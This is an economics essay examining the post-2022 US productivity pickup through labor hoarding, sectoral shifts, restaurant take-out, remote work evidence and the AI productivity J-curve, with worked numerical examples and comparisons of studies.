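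Over-retention may also be a proxy for other effects of the pandemic. Makers of home exercise equipment, for example, hired for a boom and had too many people when it ended, rather than keeping idle staff through a slump. Ilian Mihov, the INSEAD economist, thinks the same happened at large technology companies that now attribute layoffs to AI. According to 冯, an executive at one such company told him that it was not downsizing but "right-sizing", because it had hired too many people. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, also links the earlier fall in output per hour to the surge in hiring around 2022. Luck's conclusion that the gain is temporary would still hold, because firms could use up the surplus only once, whether they had hoarded workers or overhired.

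It would not hold if the industries that kept their staff differed from the others in some more lasting way. For example, a firm whose employees could work from home had less reason to lay them off in 2020, and may have changed how it operates since then.

Luck's test of labor hoarding has a further gap, because his result is for hours alone. Slower growth in hours raises productivity only if output holds up. If output growth slows just as much, the industry has released workers without becoming more productive. He tests the AI measures more strictly, reporting results for both hours and productivity.

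His industry data also end in 2024. Luck says the results rule out AI effects large enough to move whole industries by that year, but not smaller or later ones. Later effects may be appearing in information and communication technology industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, according to Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, cited by Fortune (2026). Brown accepted that the earlier job cuts there were probably a correction of pandemic overhiring, but they continued even as the sector boomed. By then, companies that overhired in 2021 had had more than three years to correct it.

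### How much a released surplus can explain

Working off surplus labor only returns productivity to normal. A firm that needs 100 people but employs 104 has output per worker about 4 percent below normal. The gain ends once the extra four have left or sales have grown enough to occupy them.

In 2022, when firms are supposed to have begun releasing surplus labor, US output per hour was already about 1 percent above the path it would have followed at the growth rate of the previous business cycle. By the third quarter of 2026, it was nearly 5 percent above that path. If firms had a labor surplus of 4 percent in 2022, their underlying productivity must already have been about 5 percent above the old path, and something must have raised it during the pandemic. Labor hoarding could then explain why the gain became visible only after 2022, but not what caused it. Hoarding could explain the whole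 difference only if firms were now working their staff unusually hard.

The surplus should also run out. If output grows by 2.5 percent a year and underlying productivity by 1.5 percent, a firm that keeps hours constant uses up about 1 percentage point of surplus labor each year. A surplus of 4 percent at the end of 2022 would be gone around the end of 2026. If Luck is right, growth in output per hour should soon fall back towards 1.5 percent, and firms should start hiring in line with their sales.

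Luck also likens the present to the recovery after 2009, not to the boom of the late 1990s. He rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer too, because hours were still rising between 1987 and 1995. The figures for 2026 fit neither 2009 nor the 1990s well. Output grew at annual rates of 1.5 percent in the first quarter and 1.7 percent in the second on the first estimates, while hours grew by 0.7 and 0.3 percent. In the third quarter, output growth jumped to 3.7 percent, while hours still rose slightly, by 0.1 percent. One quarter of growth above 3 percent falls far short of the 1990s boom, when output grew at 5 percent for five years, but firms that are only shedding surplus staff do not usually raise output as fast as it rose in the third quarter. Hiring Lab, writing after the second quarter, found the gap between output and hours surprisingly consistent over two years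 and interpreted it as an emerging structural shift.

According to Axios (2026), Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimate that AI investment itself contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualized GDP growth in the first quarter. That demand raises productivity by helping firms make full use of underused staff or machines, as Luck and Tedeschi describe.

### Surplus staff, shrinking sectors and closing firms

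People use "downsizing" for several changes that raise average productivity, and they have different consequences.

| What happens | Does any firm become more productive? | Where it appears in industry data |
|---|---|---|
| Firms shed surplus staff | yes, but only back to normal | growth within industries |
| Low-productivity sectors shrink as a share of employment | no | shifts between industries |
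| Weak firms close and stronger ones take their customers | not necessarily | growth within industries |

A hypothetical economy with two sectors illustrates the effect of shrinking sectors. Output per hour is $40 in hotels and restaurants and $120 in software and finance. Each sector starts with 500 hours of work, and then 50 hours move from hotels and restaurants to software and finance.

| | Output per hour | Hours before | Output before | Hours after | Output after |
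|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | $40 | 500 | $20,000 | 450 | $18,000 |
| Software and finance | $120 | 500 | $60,000 | 550 | $66,000 |
| Whole economy | $80, later $84 | 1,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | $84,000 |

National output per hour rises by 5 percent, from $80 to $84, although neither sector's output per hour has risen. If the hours stay where they are, national output per hour stays at $84, but its growth returns to zero the next year.

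Economists use a shift-share calculation to separate such movements from real improvements. Hobijn and colleagues divide the growth of national output per hour into three parts:

**national growth = growth within industries + effect of shifts in value added + effect of shifts in hours**

Growth within industries is calculated by weighting each industry's productivity growth by its fixed share of value added in a base period. The effect of shifts in value added is negative when production moves towards industries where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, whose standard example was the performing arts, where a string quartet cannot play much faster than it did a century ago.

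The effect of shifts in hours, or Denison effect, depends on industries' productivity levels rather than their productivity growth rates. Each industry's contribution is its share of value added minus its share of hours, multiplied by how much faster its hours grow than total hours. In the example, hotels and restaurants have 25 percent of value added and 50 percent of hours, and their hours fall by 10 percent, so they contribute (0.25 − 0.50) × (−0.10), or 2.5 percent. Software and finance contribute (0.75 − 0.50) × 0.10, also 2.5 percent. Together they account for the full 5 percent.

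BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026), from the research department of a Canadian bank, gives a large role to workers moving between sectors. It describes workers leaving hospitality, some kinds of retail and personal services during and after the pandemic, while employment grew quickly in technology, professional services and finance. It does not estimate how much this added to productivity.

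Estimates by Hobijn and colleagues suggest that the movement of labor between sectors added little to productivity growth. From 2008 to 2019, shifts in hours reduced national productivity growth by about 0.2 points a year, because employment grew disproportionately in education, the arts and leisure, and slowly in information and manufacturing. Since 2020 the effect has been close to zero. Shifts in value added hardly mattered in either period. On balance, workers have stopped moving towards low-productivity sectors but have not started moving towards high-productivity ones.

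The end of a 0.2-point drag equals between a fifth and three-tenths of an acceleration of 0.7 to 1.1 points. It is about twice the 0.1 points a year that executives credited to AI in the original four-country survey, and equal to the 0.2 points in the survey's later revision. But the data stop in mid-2024 and cover all of the pandemic, so the figure for the years since 2022 could be different. The rest of the pickup must come from within industries. Hobijn and colleagues put that contribution at 1.17 points a year before the pandemic and 1.49 points after, although one passage of their article says that it shrank.

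They also show that the jump in output per hour in 2020 and the later decline happened mostly within industries. Removing shifts between industries makes both only slightly smaller. This casts doubt on the common explanation that output per hour jumped because restaurants, hotels and shops closed and dropped out of the average.

Shift-share calculations cannot show whether weak firms closed, because an industry's average productivity rises whether every firm improves or the worst ones disappear. If a town has two equally busy repair shops, one producing $60 per hour and the other $40, the average is $50. It rises to $60 if the weaker shop closes and its workers and customers move to the stronger one. BMO Economics believes that the pandemic closed less efficient businesses and let stronger ones expand, but again gives no estimate. It also expects new firms to help, since Americans have filed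 about 450,000 business applications a month since June 2020, compared with 237,500 a month in 2009–2019, though many applications never lead to a firm with employees. Researchers need data on individual businesses to find out what happened inside an industry.

### Why restaurants became more productive

Restaurants employ about 7 percent of private nonfarm workers in the United States. *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) reports that their real sales per employee had no trend from 1992 to 2019, collapsed briefly in 2020, then rose to about 15 percent above the old level and stayed there. Total sales were about 20 percent higher than in 2015–2019, with 5 percent more employees, who worked slightly shorter weeks than just before the pandemic.

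To find the cause, the researchers combined mobile phone locations with card payments for more than 100,000 fast-food restaurants and coffee shops from 2019 to 2022. They had no staff lists, so they counted every visit of more than four hours as an employee's shift. They followed the same restaurants over time and found that individual restaurants had become more productive, which closures alone would not explain. However, the sample contains few closures and covers mostly national chains.

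Several other explanations did not fit the data. Restaurants had not become larger, since the average number of employees per establishment fell from 19.0 in 2019 to 17.9 in 2022. Higher prices could not be the main reason either, because customer visits per employee also rose.

Customers' visits had become shorter. Before the pandemic, about half lasted ten minutes or less. By the end of 2022 over 60 percent did, and the use of delivery apps had risen at the same time. If kitchens had become faster, some visits of 11 to 20 minutes should have immediately become shorter, but the share of visits in that range did not fall when the share of the shortest visits jumped. The researchers therefore think that more people were collecting take-out or having food delivered.

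Restaurants with a larger shift to short visits also had larger productivity gains. Real sales per employee are an estimated 10 percent or so higher when 10 percent of a restaurant's visits change from 21–60 minutes to ten minutes or less. Given the change in visits across the whole sample, this relationship implies a productivity gain of 11.3 percent, which is most of the industry's surge. The implied gain is 22 percent at McDonald's and Starbucks but 2 percent at Pizza Hut, where take-out was presumably already common.

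This is a correlation, and a well-run restaurant may attract take-out customers and be efficient for other reasons. The researchers measured the shift in visits only up to April 2022 because a supplier changed how it processed phone data in May, which disrupted the series. Some of the gain is work that moved outside the restaurant, since customers now clean up after their own meals at home and drivers who deliver for an app do not count as restaurant staff.

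Even so, a change in customers' habits raised productivity in a large industry where few firms use AI. Food services and hotels were in the bottom quarter of sectors by AI use in Highfill and Samuels's 2022 data. If restaurants produce 2 percent of the economy's value added, a 15 percent gain in their productivity raises national output per hour by 0.3 percent, slightly more than the 0.24 percent that US executives credited to AI over three years. Most of the gain came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

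## Remote work as an explanation

Working from home spread in the pandemic and outlasted it. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom argues that it explains more of the US productivity pickup than AI does. *America's productivity boom started before AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes what he wrote to Fortune in May 2026, that the data show "a clear post-2020 surge in productivity growth exactly when WFH ramped up". In a LinkedIn post the same week, he wrote that working from home helps people start businesses and lets more people take jobs. His fullest account of the mechanisms, *Remote Work's Growth Gift* (Bloom, 2024), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, follows Solow in sorting the effects of remote work into labor, capital and productivity.

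### The scale and timing of the change

Before the pandemic, Americans worked about 5 percent of paid full days at home. The share passed 60 percent at its peak and had settled at about 30 percent by the end of 2023. The Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future*, which draws on interviews with Bloom, puts it at more than a quarter in early 2026.

The size of the increase depends on what researchers count.

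| Measure | Before the pandemic | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Paid full days worked at home | about 5% | about 30% in late 2023, over 25% in early 2026 |
| Workers who did some or all of their work at home | 24% in 2019 | 34% in 2022, fairly steady afterwards |
| Private-sector workers who mainly worked at home | 6.5% in 2019 | about 12 points higher in 2022, averaged across industries |

Bloom bases his statement that working from home is five times as common as before on the first row, which combines two kinds of survey. Barrero, Bloom and Davis's *Evolution of Work From Home* (2023) takes the earlier figures from time-use surveys and most of the later ones from an online survey that began in May 2020. The second row, from Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026), uses a single time-use survey throughout but includes people who did only part of their work at home. The third row leaves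 out anyone who spends most of the week at the office. The government's monthly household survey is also hard to compare over time. It dropped a reference to COVID-19 from its remote-work question in December 2023, which may have changed the answers, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2025).

All three measures show a large increase that began well before generative AI, which supports Bloom's argument about timing. But the yearly changes in remote work and productivity match less well. The San Francisco Fed (2024) reported that the 2020 jump in output per hour had faded by the beginning of 2023. The sustained growth came after mid-2022, when the share of days worked at home had stopped rising. If remote work caused that growth, its effects must have taken two years or more to appear.

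### Which effects would show up in productivity

Bloom's channels would affect the statistics in different ways.

| Channel | Output per hour | TFP | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People produce more or less in an hour at home | changes | changes | changes |
| Fewer people quit | rises | rises | rises |
| Employers hire from a wider area | rises | rises | rises |
| More people are able to work | unchanged or slightly lower | roughly unchanged | rises |
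| Firms need less office space | unchanged at first | rises | rises once the space has another use |
| People start more businesses | depends on how productive the new firms are | depends on the same | rises |

The table leaves out the benefit employees value most, which is less commuting. Bloom calculates that a typical employee spends 45 hours a week in the office and another 8 commuting, so working at home three days a week saves about 5 hours. In surveys, employees say hybrid work, a mix of home and office days, is worth the same to them as an 8 percent raise. Statisticians do not count commuting as hours worked, so if employees spend the saved time with their children, they are better off but measured productivity is unchanged.

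### Output at home

The best experiment on hybrid work was a six-month trial at Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company, with 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) analyzed it in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. Trip.com designed and ran the trial, and Liang is affiliated with the company. From August 2021, employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even-numbered days came in all week.

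The two groups received similar performance grades over the next two years, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in promotions. The 653 software engineers among them wrote about the same amount of code. These results rule out only large effects, namely differences of more than 10 percent in code written or more than half a letter grade in performance. The trial could have missed a gain or loss of 2 or 3 percent, which would matter a great deal nationally. Employees used only about half of the home days they were offered, so the trial mostly compares one day a week at home with none.

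Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6 percent. Afterward, they thought it raised productivity by 1.0 percent. But self-assessed productivity rose about as much among employees who stayed in the office as among those who worked at home. As with AI, people's opinion of a new way of working can improve without any measurable change in their output.

Fully remote work has done worse in several studies. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, randomly assigned data-entry workers in India to work at home or in an office. Those at home were 18 percent less productive. Two-thirds of the gap appeared on the first day, and the rest developed because office workers learned faster. Workers who preferred to be at home were 12 percent faster and more accurate at the start, but working there reduced their productivity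 by 27 percent, compared with 13 percent for workers who preferred the office. Some of those who preferred home had children or other people to care for. Letting employees choose where to work therefore does not ensure that the people at home are the ones who work well there.

Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington found a smaller gap in American call centers. In *Working Remotely*, they compared 344 remote and 1,621 on-site workers at a large US company before the pandemic. Remote workers answered 11 percent fewer calls per hour, although the system sent calls to both groups at random. The comparison alone cannot show whether working at home slowed people down or slower people took the remote jobs. When the pandemic sent the on-site workers home, they became slightly less productive. In an earlier trial by Bloom and other colleagues at a Chinese call center, people produced more at home. Emanuel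 and Harrington suggest that stronger incentive pay at the Chinese company may have kept people working.

Bloom accepts most of this. In 2024 he wrote that hybrid work has little effect on productivity and that fully remote work is perhaps neutral. By 2026, according to the Kenan Institute, he linked fully remote work to a productivity drop of about 10 percent compared with similar in-person jobs, which firms accept because they save on space and wages. If 10 percent of employees are fully remote and each produces 10 percent less per hour, national output per hour is about 1 percent lower than it would be with everyone on site. The actual loss since 2019 would be smaller, because some of those employees already worked remotely then. His case for a national gain must therefore depend on the other channels.

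### Fewer people quitting

At Trip.com, 7.2 percent of the office group quit during the six months, compared with 4.8 percent of the hybrid group. The difference was largest among women, non-managers and people with long commutes. The company estimated that each departure cost about $20,000 in recruitment and training, so the 2.4-point difference saved about $480 per employee over the six months.

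Fewer departures raise productivity because recruiters and trainers spend less time replacing people, and because experienced staff produce more than beginners. Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a graduate costs about half a year's salary. If hybrid work prevents 4.8 departures per 100 employees a year, it saves 2.4 percent of payroll. About 30 percent of the workforce has hybrid schedules, so the saving would be about 0.7 percent of all wages. With wages at 53 percent of output, that is roughly 0.4 percent of output.

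Even this small gain is probably an overestimate for the whole economy. The confidence interval for the fall in quitting runs from less than 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points. A company that offers hybrid work when its rivals do not can also keep people who would otherwise leave for a more flexible employer. That advantage disappears once every employer offers it, although less commuting still gives people one less reason to leave.

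### Hiring, labor supply, offices and new firms

In 2024, Bloom gave the most weight to hiring. A company that needs its staff in New York every day can hire only people who live nearby, while a company with remote jobs can hire from anywhere in the world. He thinks choosing from 10,000 qualified candidates instead of 10 produces much better matches between people and jobs. Better matches would raise output per hour, and because standard measures of labor quality cover only education and experience, most of the gain would count as TFP.

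There is little direct evidence of such gains. Song (2026), in *Remote Work*, studied companies that make mobile apps, using job advertisements to identify when each company adopted remote work. After adopting it, companies released more major versions and new features per app than those that had not. Teams with experience of open-source projects, where people already divide work into separate pieces, gained more. Remote work also let teams hire more people and add skills, which supports Bloom's account. But Song measured output per app, and a larger team that releases more features may not produce more per hour.

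The labor-supply effect has better support, but it would not raise productivity. Bloom notes that about 2 million more people with disabilities work in the United States than before the pandemic, mostly in occupations where many people work at home. Employment of women of prime working age has also risen about 2 percent faster than that of men. These people add to both output and hours, so output per hour stays about the same, or may fall slightly because the existing equipment is spread over more hours. CSIS found that the pickup in productivity came from slower growth in hours. By bringing more people into work, remote work may have kept that growth from slowing further, but the added workers cannot have produced the pickup.

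Giving up office space mainly affects TFP. Suppose a consultancy moves to a smaller building, so that its capital per hour falls by 6 percent, and its staff produce as much per hour as before. With a capital share of one-third, the growth-accounting identity gives:

**0% = ⅓ × (−6%) + 2%**

Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 2 percent, but output per hour does not change. Part of the TFP gain is an illusion if employees now work in their spare rooms, because the firm's accounts do not include that space. The economy also gains nothing from an empty building until somebody lives in it or rents it, or until fewer new ones are built. Bloom expects the savings on offices, roads and land to raise output by a few percent over several decades, which is too slow to explain growth since 2022.

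Remote work also makes it cheaper to start a company, since the founder does not need an office. New firms add output and hours, but they raise average productivity only if they produce more per hour than the firms whose staff and customers they take. Nobody has measured how much of the rise in business formation since 2020 comes from remote work.

### Why industry comparisons disagree

If remote work raised productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in industries where many people can work at home. In *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth?*, Fernald, Goode and colleagues (2024) tested this for the San Francisco Fed with 43 industries. They scored each occupation from 0, for jobs such as waiting tables that nobody can do at home, to 1, for jobs such as mathematical research. They then averaged the scores for each industry using its 2018 mix of occupations. Data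 processing scored 0.88, and hotels and restaurants scored less than 0.1.

From the end of 2019 to early 2023, productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster in industries where the share of jobs that could be done remotely was 10 percentage points higher. But productivity in industries with more of these jobs had also grown faster before the pandemic. When Fernald and colleagues subtracted each industry's average growth for 2006–2019, the relationship almost disappeared. They found the same for 2020 alone and for 2021–2023.

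Sabrina Wulff Pabilonia and Jill Janocha Redmond, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reached a more favorable conclusion in October 2024. They compared 61 industries by how much the share of people working mainly at home had risen. From 2019 to 2022, TFP growth was 0.9 percentage points faster for every 10-percentage-point rise in that share. After they subtracted growth in 2007–2019, the difference was 0.5 percentage points and significant only at the 10 percent level.

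| | Fernald and colleagues | Pabilonia and Redmond |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | 43, without real estate | 61, with real estate |
| Remote work | share of jobs people could do at home | rise in the share of people who mainly did |
| Productivity | value added per hour | TFP |
| Before subtracting earlier growth | positive | positive |
| After subtracting earlier growth | close to zero | positive but weaker |

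The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In a footnote, Pabilonia and Redmond report that they too found no significant link between remote work and output per hour after allowing for earlier growth. They did find a link with TFP, which they attribute mainly to savings on things other than labor. In industries where remote work rose by 10 more percentage points, the cost of office buildings per unit of output grew about 4 points more slowly, capital costs 3 points, purchased services 2 points and labor costs 1 point. Two large industries account for most of the office result. These savings make firms more efficient, but they do not explain why output per hour has grown faster.

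The choice of remote-work measure could also matter. Fernald and colleagues based their scores on the jobs that existed in 2018, so an industry's success during the pandemic could not influence its score. The actual share of people working at home depends on decisions made during the pandemic. A software company with booming sales, for example, may have needed to hire people all over the country, so that growth led to remote work. But a score for potential remote work does not distinguish between an industry that sent everyone home and one that called everyone back.

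Both comparisons include 2020 and 2021, when in-person industries faced lockdowns and distancing rules. TFP in air transportation fell by 11.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2021, which makes almost any office industry look strong by comparison. Results also varied widely among office industries. In data processing, the share of people working at home rose by 44 percentage points and TFP grew by 6.2 percent a year. In insurance, the share rose by 34 points, but TFP fell by 2.7 percent a year.

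Pabilonia and Redmond calculate that the rise in remote work was associated with a TFP gain of 1.1 points in the average industry from 2019 to 2022, and they conclude that remote work contributed substantially to productivity growth. That calculation uses their estimate before adjusting for earlier growth. With the adjusted estimate, the gain would be about 0.6 points. Neither number measures a national effect, because comparing industries shows only which ones grew faster than others.

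*Remote Work and Productivity Growth 2019–23* (Redmond and Pabilonia, 2025), a preliminary update that extends the data to 2023, finds that the link between remote work and TFP is slightly smaller and no longer marked as significant, while the link with output per hour has become larger and significant. These figures do not appear to subtract earlier growth. Redmond and Pabilonia plan to investigate why capital per hour has increased. That increase could explain why the link is now clearer for output per hour than for TFP.

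Productivity growth by sector since 2019 gives Bloom some support. In The Economist's *America is experiencing a productivity miracle* (2026), some of the largest accelerations are in professional services and the management of companies, where a third or more of staff mainly worked at home in 2022. The magazine credits videoconferencing, cloud computing and smartphones, which offices had had for years without fully using. But productivity in the information sector, where nearly two-fifths of staff mainly worked at home, grew no faster in 2019–2024 than in 2000–2019. Professional firms and software companies also use AI heavily, so comparing industries cannot easily separate the effects of remote work from those of AI since 2023.

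### One shift or lasting growth

A country can move from 5 to 30 percent of workdays at home only once, so any resulting gain in output per hour would raise growth only temporarily. Because the share of workdays at home has been flat or falling since 2023, remote work can explain growth in 2025 and 2026 only if its benefits arrive late.

*Decoding the Productivity Puzzle* (Tito, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board note, offers evidence of such a delay. Tito measured the share of jobs in each sector that rely on e-mail, memos and phone calls, and compared changes in that share since 2003 with later productivity. Output per hour responded most after about three years and TFP after about six. The effects of a shift in 2020 would therefore peak around 2023 for output per hour and 2026 for TFP.

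The estimates also suggest that the gain does not last. In the data the Federal Reserve published with the note, the effect on output per hour falls from 0.17 after three years to 0.03 after ten, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the level of productivity peaks in 2023 and then declines towards its old path, remote work would have slowed growth after 2023.

Tito's second method gives much larger effects, which do not fade. To rule out the possibility that productive sectors created more remote-capable jobs, Tito predicted those jobs from other countries' imports of computers and communication equipment. On this estimate, the 5-point rise in remote-capable jobs since the pandemic should raise the productivity index by 8 points within three years, but the index rose by only 5 between 2019 and 2022. Tito thinks the rest may still come. The estimate seems more likely to be too high, because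 better and cheaper computers raise productivity in many ways unrelated to remote work. Tito's measure of remote ability is closely correlated with computer ownership and internet use, so it may largely reflect computerization.

Better hiring could produce a delayed gain, since employers improve their matches only as jobs become vacant. Suppose 30 percent of jobs allow some remote work, a fifth of those change hands each year, and each new match is 2 percent more productive. Output per hour would then grow about 0.12 points a year faster for five years. To account for the whole acceleration of at least 0.7 points, new matches would have to be about 12 percent more productive.

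Bloom also suggests that remote work could keep raising growth because, with perhaps ten times as many people working from home each day, technology companies have more reason to improve the cameras, screens and software they use. The share of US patent applications that repeatedly mention remote work was flat until 2020 and has risen since. This shows that inventors have responded, but not yet that users produce more. If remote work had mainly improved matching, tools and the use of offices, TFP should also have picked up. Axios reports that Stripe's Ernie Tedeschi finds TFP has changed little while output per hour has risen.

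### Other countries and unrecorded hours

By Bloom's own figures, about 30 percent of workers in the United States, Europe and Asia usually work hybrid, yet other rich countries have had no comparable productivity revival. Something else may have cancelled out their gains from remote work. The Economist notes that Americans pay about half as much for electricity as Europeans, and that during the pandemic the US government mostly gave people cash, while many European governments paid to keep workers in their existing jobs. Americans who lost their jobs could then move to more efficient firms. But if cheap energy and job changes explain why the United States did better, remote work can explain less of the difference.

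Working from home also makes hours harder to record. Employers may not know how long salaried staff work in the evening, and at Trip.com employees said they ran errands during the day and caught up later. Suppose people work an unrecorded half-hour on each eight-hour day at home. Since the share of days worked at home has risen by about 20 points, recorded hours would be about 1.3 percent too low and output per hour about 1.3 percent too high. This error would account for roughly a quarter of the gap between US output per hour and its earlier path. If people instead work less at home than they report, true productivity has risen more than measured productivity.

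Misreported hours affect measured productivity growth only if the amount of misreporting changes, and most of any change should have come in 2020, when people began working from home. Fernald and colleagues cite earlier work that allowed for extra hours worked off the clock and still found essentially no relationship between teleworkable jobs and productivity growth.

Researchers could also test Bloom's argument by studying the return to the office. More than half of the 100 largest US companies now require employees to come in full-time, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bloom expects such orders to cause anger and departures, so these companies' output per hour should fall relative to similar firms that stayed hybrid. Researchers would have to separate the disruption caused by the change from the effect of office work, and exclude companies that use the orders to prepare for layoffs, as Bloom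 suspects some do.

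## Gains that are delayed or unmeasured

The benefits of AI, like those of remote work, may arrive late, and economists have a formal model of the delay for AI. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that official TFP figures are too low while firms reorganize around a new technology and too high once the reorganization produces benefits.

### How the J-curve works

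When a firm adopts a technology such as electricity, computers or AI, it also retrains staff, cleans up its data, rewrites its procedures and perhaps changes what it sells. The firm pays wages for this work now, and the work creates a lasting asset that economists call intangible capital. Statisticians count software and research as investment but mostly leave out training and reorganization. They record the hours worked but not the asset, so the firm seems to produce less with the same inputs. Later, the asset helps the firm sell more, but because statisticians never recorded that asset, the improvement looks like higher efficiency.

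Suppose an accounting firm works 200,000 hours a year and has value added of $20 million. In year 1, its staff spend 10,000 of those hours learning to use AI and reorganizing client files. In year 2, everyone is back on client work, and the new methods bring in an extra $300,000.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on client work | 200,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours on reorganization | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
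| Measured output | $20.0 million | $19.0 million | $20.3 million |
| New asset, which nobody records | 0 | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Measured output per hour | $100 | $95 | $101.50 |
| Output per hour including the asset | $100 | $100 | $101.50 |
| Measured TFP compared with before | | −5% | +1.5% |
| True TFP compared with before | | 0% | 0% |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the firm produces as much as before if one counts the asset. In year 2, measured productivity rises by 6.8 percent. True TFP has not changed, because the extra $300,000 is the return on an investment (about 8 percent a year if the asset lasts four years). Statisticians correctly measure year 2 output per hour at $101.50, but they wrongly attribute the gain to TFP, when it comes from the additional capital behind each hour of work.

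In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) derive the error for a whole economy. In simplified form:

**true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = hidden investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)**

If hidden investment in AI equals 2 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year, while the stock of AI capital grows by 30 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.2 percentage points too low. If investment growth then slows to 20 percent while the stock keeps growing at the same rate, measured TFP growth is 0.2 percentage points too high. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if firms still spend heavily on reorganization.

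Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the value of assets that do not appear in company accounts. If investors pay more for a company than its recorded assets are worth, part of the difference may be the value of these unrecorded assets. Among listed US companies from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of research capital was associated with roughly $2 to $3 of market value.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger distortions for software and computers. After adjusting for the hidden capital that went with them, they put the level of US TFP 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official TFP growth was therefore too low by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. Firms had begun to buy computers decades earlier, so the upward part of the curve can evidently take a very long time to arrive.

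### What the model predicts for 2026

Spending on AI is still growing fast. Four US technology companies planned to spend up to $670 billion on AI infrastructure this year, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. If firms that use AI are also putting more time into reorganizing each year, the United States is on the early part of the curve, and measured productivity growth should be lower than true growth.

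The model could then explain why executives see so little effect, but not why national productivity growth picked up after 2022. For that, productivity gains at firms that have finished reorganizing would have to outweigh losses at firms that are just starting. This is possible, but few firms had started by 2022.

In a study for CSIS, Luck finds that growth in capital slowed along with growth in hours. He considers this hard to reconcile with large investments in labor-saving technology unless statisticians are badly mismeasuring intangible capital, so the J-curve remains a possible explanation.

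In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much hidden investment firms would have needed for AI to explain why US GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. The total for 2017 was $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times the $26–39 billion that companies visibly invested in AI. They found this ratio plausible because earlier research had associated each dollar of computers with up to $12 of market value.

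Their calculation overstates how much hidden investment can explain. A constant $107 billion of hidden investment lowers the level of measured output but not its growth after the first year. To hold growth down by 0.55 percentage points every year, hidden investment would have to rise by $107 billion each year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves thought that AI could explain little of the slowdown before 2017.

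The same arithmetic applies to staff time. Half a percent of a 40-hour week is 12 minutes. For AI training and reorganization to lower measured productivity growth by half a point three years in a row, the average employee would have to spend 12 minutes a week on them in the first year, 24 in the second and 36 in the third, all taken from work that produces measured output. That is conceivable in a country where employees use generative AI for 1.8 hours a week, but it is a lot for firms that mostly use AI lightly.

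### Evidence of reorganization

Nobody has measured how much time US firms spend reorganizing around AI. The budgets finance chiefs reported in the CFO Survey are small, but they leave out existing staff's working hours, the main hidden cost in the model. In Denmark, most of the new tasks that workers attributed to AI involved checking its output or fitting it into existing work, which is the kind of effort the model describes.

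European company accounts suggest that spending on training, software and data infrastructure may increase the productivity gains from AI. In the BIS study of 12,000 firms, according to Imas, each additional percentage point spent on training was associated with a productivity gain from AI that was 5.9 points larger. Each additional point spent on software and data infrastructure was associated with a gain that was 2.4 points larger. But firms that train their staff well are probably better managed in other ways too. The 5.9-point difference seems too large to be the result of training alone, since the average gain is 4 percent.

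Executives describe adoption as unfinished. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports on a dinner for heads of human resources. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Others thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Brian Elliott, an adviser at the workplace consultancy Charter, told Peck that programmers write code faster with AI, but companies are no faster at deciding what to do with it. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consultancy AlixPartners, said companies stop projects when they might be liable for an AI agent's mistakes.

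Hornby acknowledges that consultants earn money when companies have not finished adopting AI. Their clients would also make much the same complaints if AI could do little for them beyond speeding up e-mail.

### Have early adopters pulled ahead?

A better test is whether the firms that started using AI first have become more productive than the rest. The study of US establishments in 2017 and 2021 found losses followed by gains, which supports the J-curve, but research by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, which Imas also summarizes, does not support it. They measured AI investment by the number of AI specialists on the payroll and followed US firms until 2018. After eight years, firms with substantially more of these specialists had about 20 percent more sales and 18 percent more employees, but their sales per worker and TFP were no higher. The extra growth came from new products. Eight years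 should have been long enough for a productivity gain to appear, although these firms were building prediction systems rather than giving chatbots to their staff.

More recent company data show no clear lead either. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms, according to Peck. A few companies could have made large gains without noticeably changing an average of nearly 500. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who led the J-curve work, believes that such companies exist and that they finish weeks of work in hours by handing whole processes to AI agents.

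The J-curve is hard to refute because its defenders can read weak productivity as investment and strong productivity as the return on it. To test it fairly, researchers would need to choose a group of firms and a deadline in advance. They could, for example, compare firms that redesigned their workflows around AI in 2025 with similar firms that did not. If the firms that redesigned their workflows had no higher value added per hour by 2030, the model would have failed for those firms. It would also count against the model if the time firms spend on AI training levelled off across the economy and measured productivity still did not rise.

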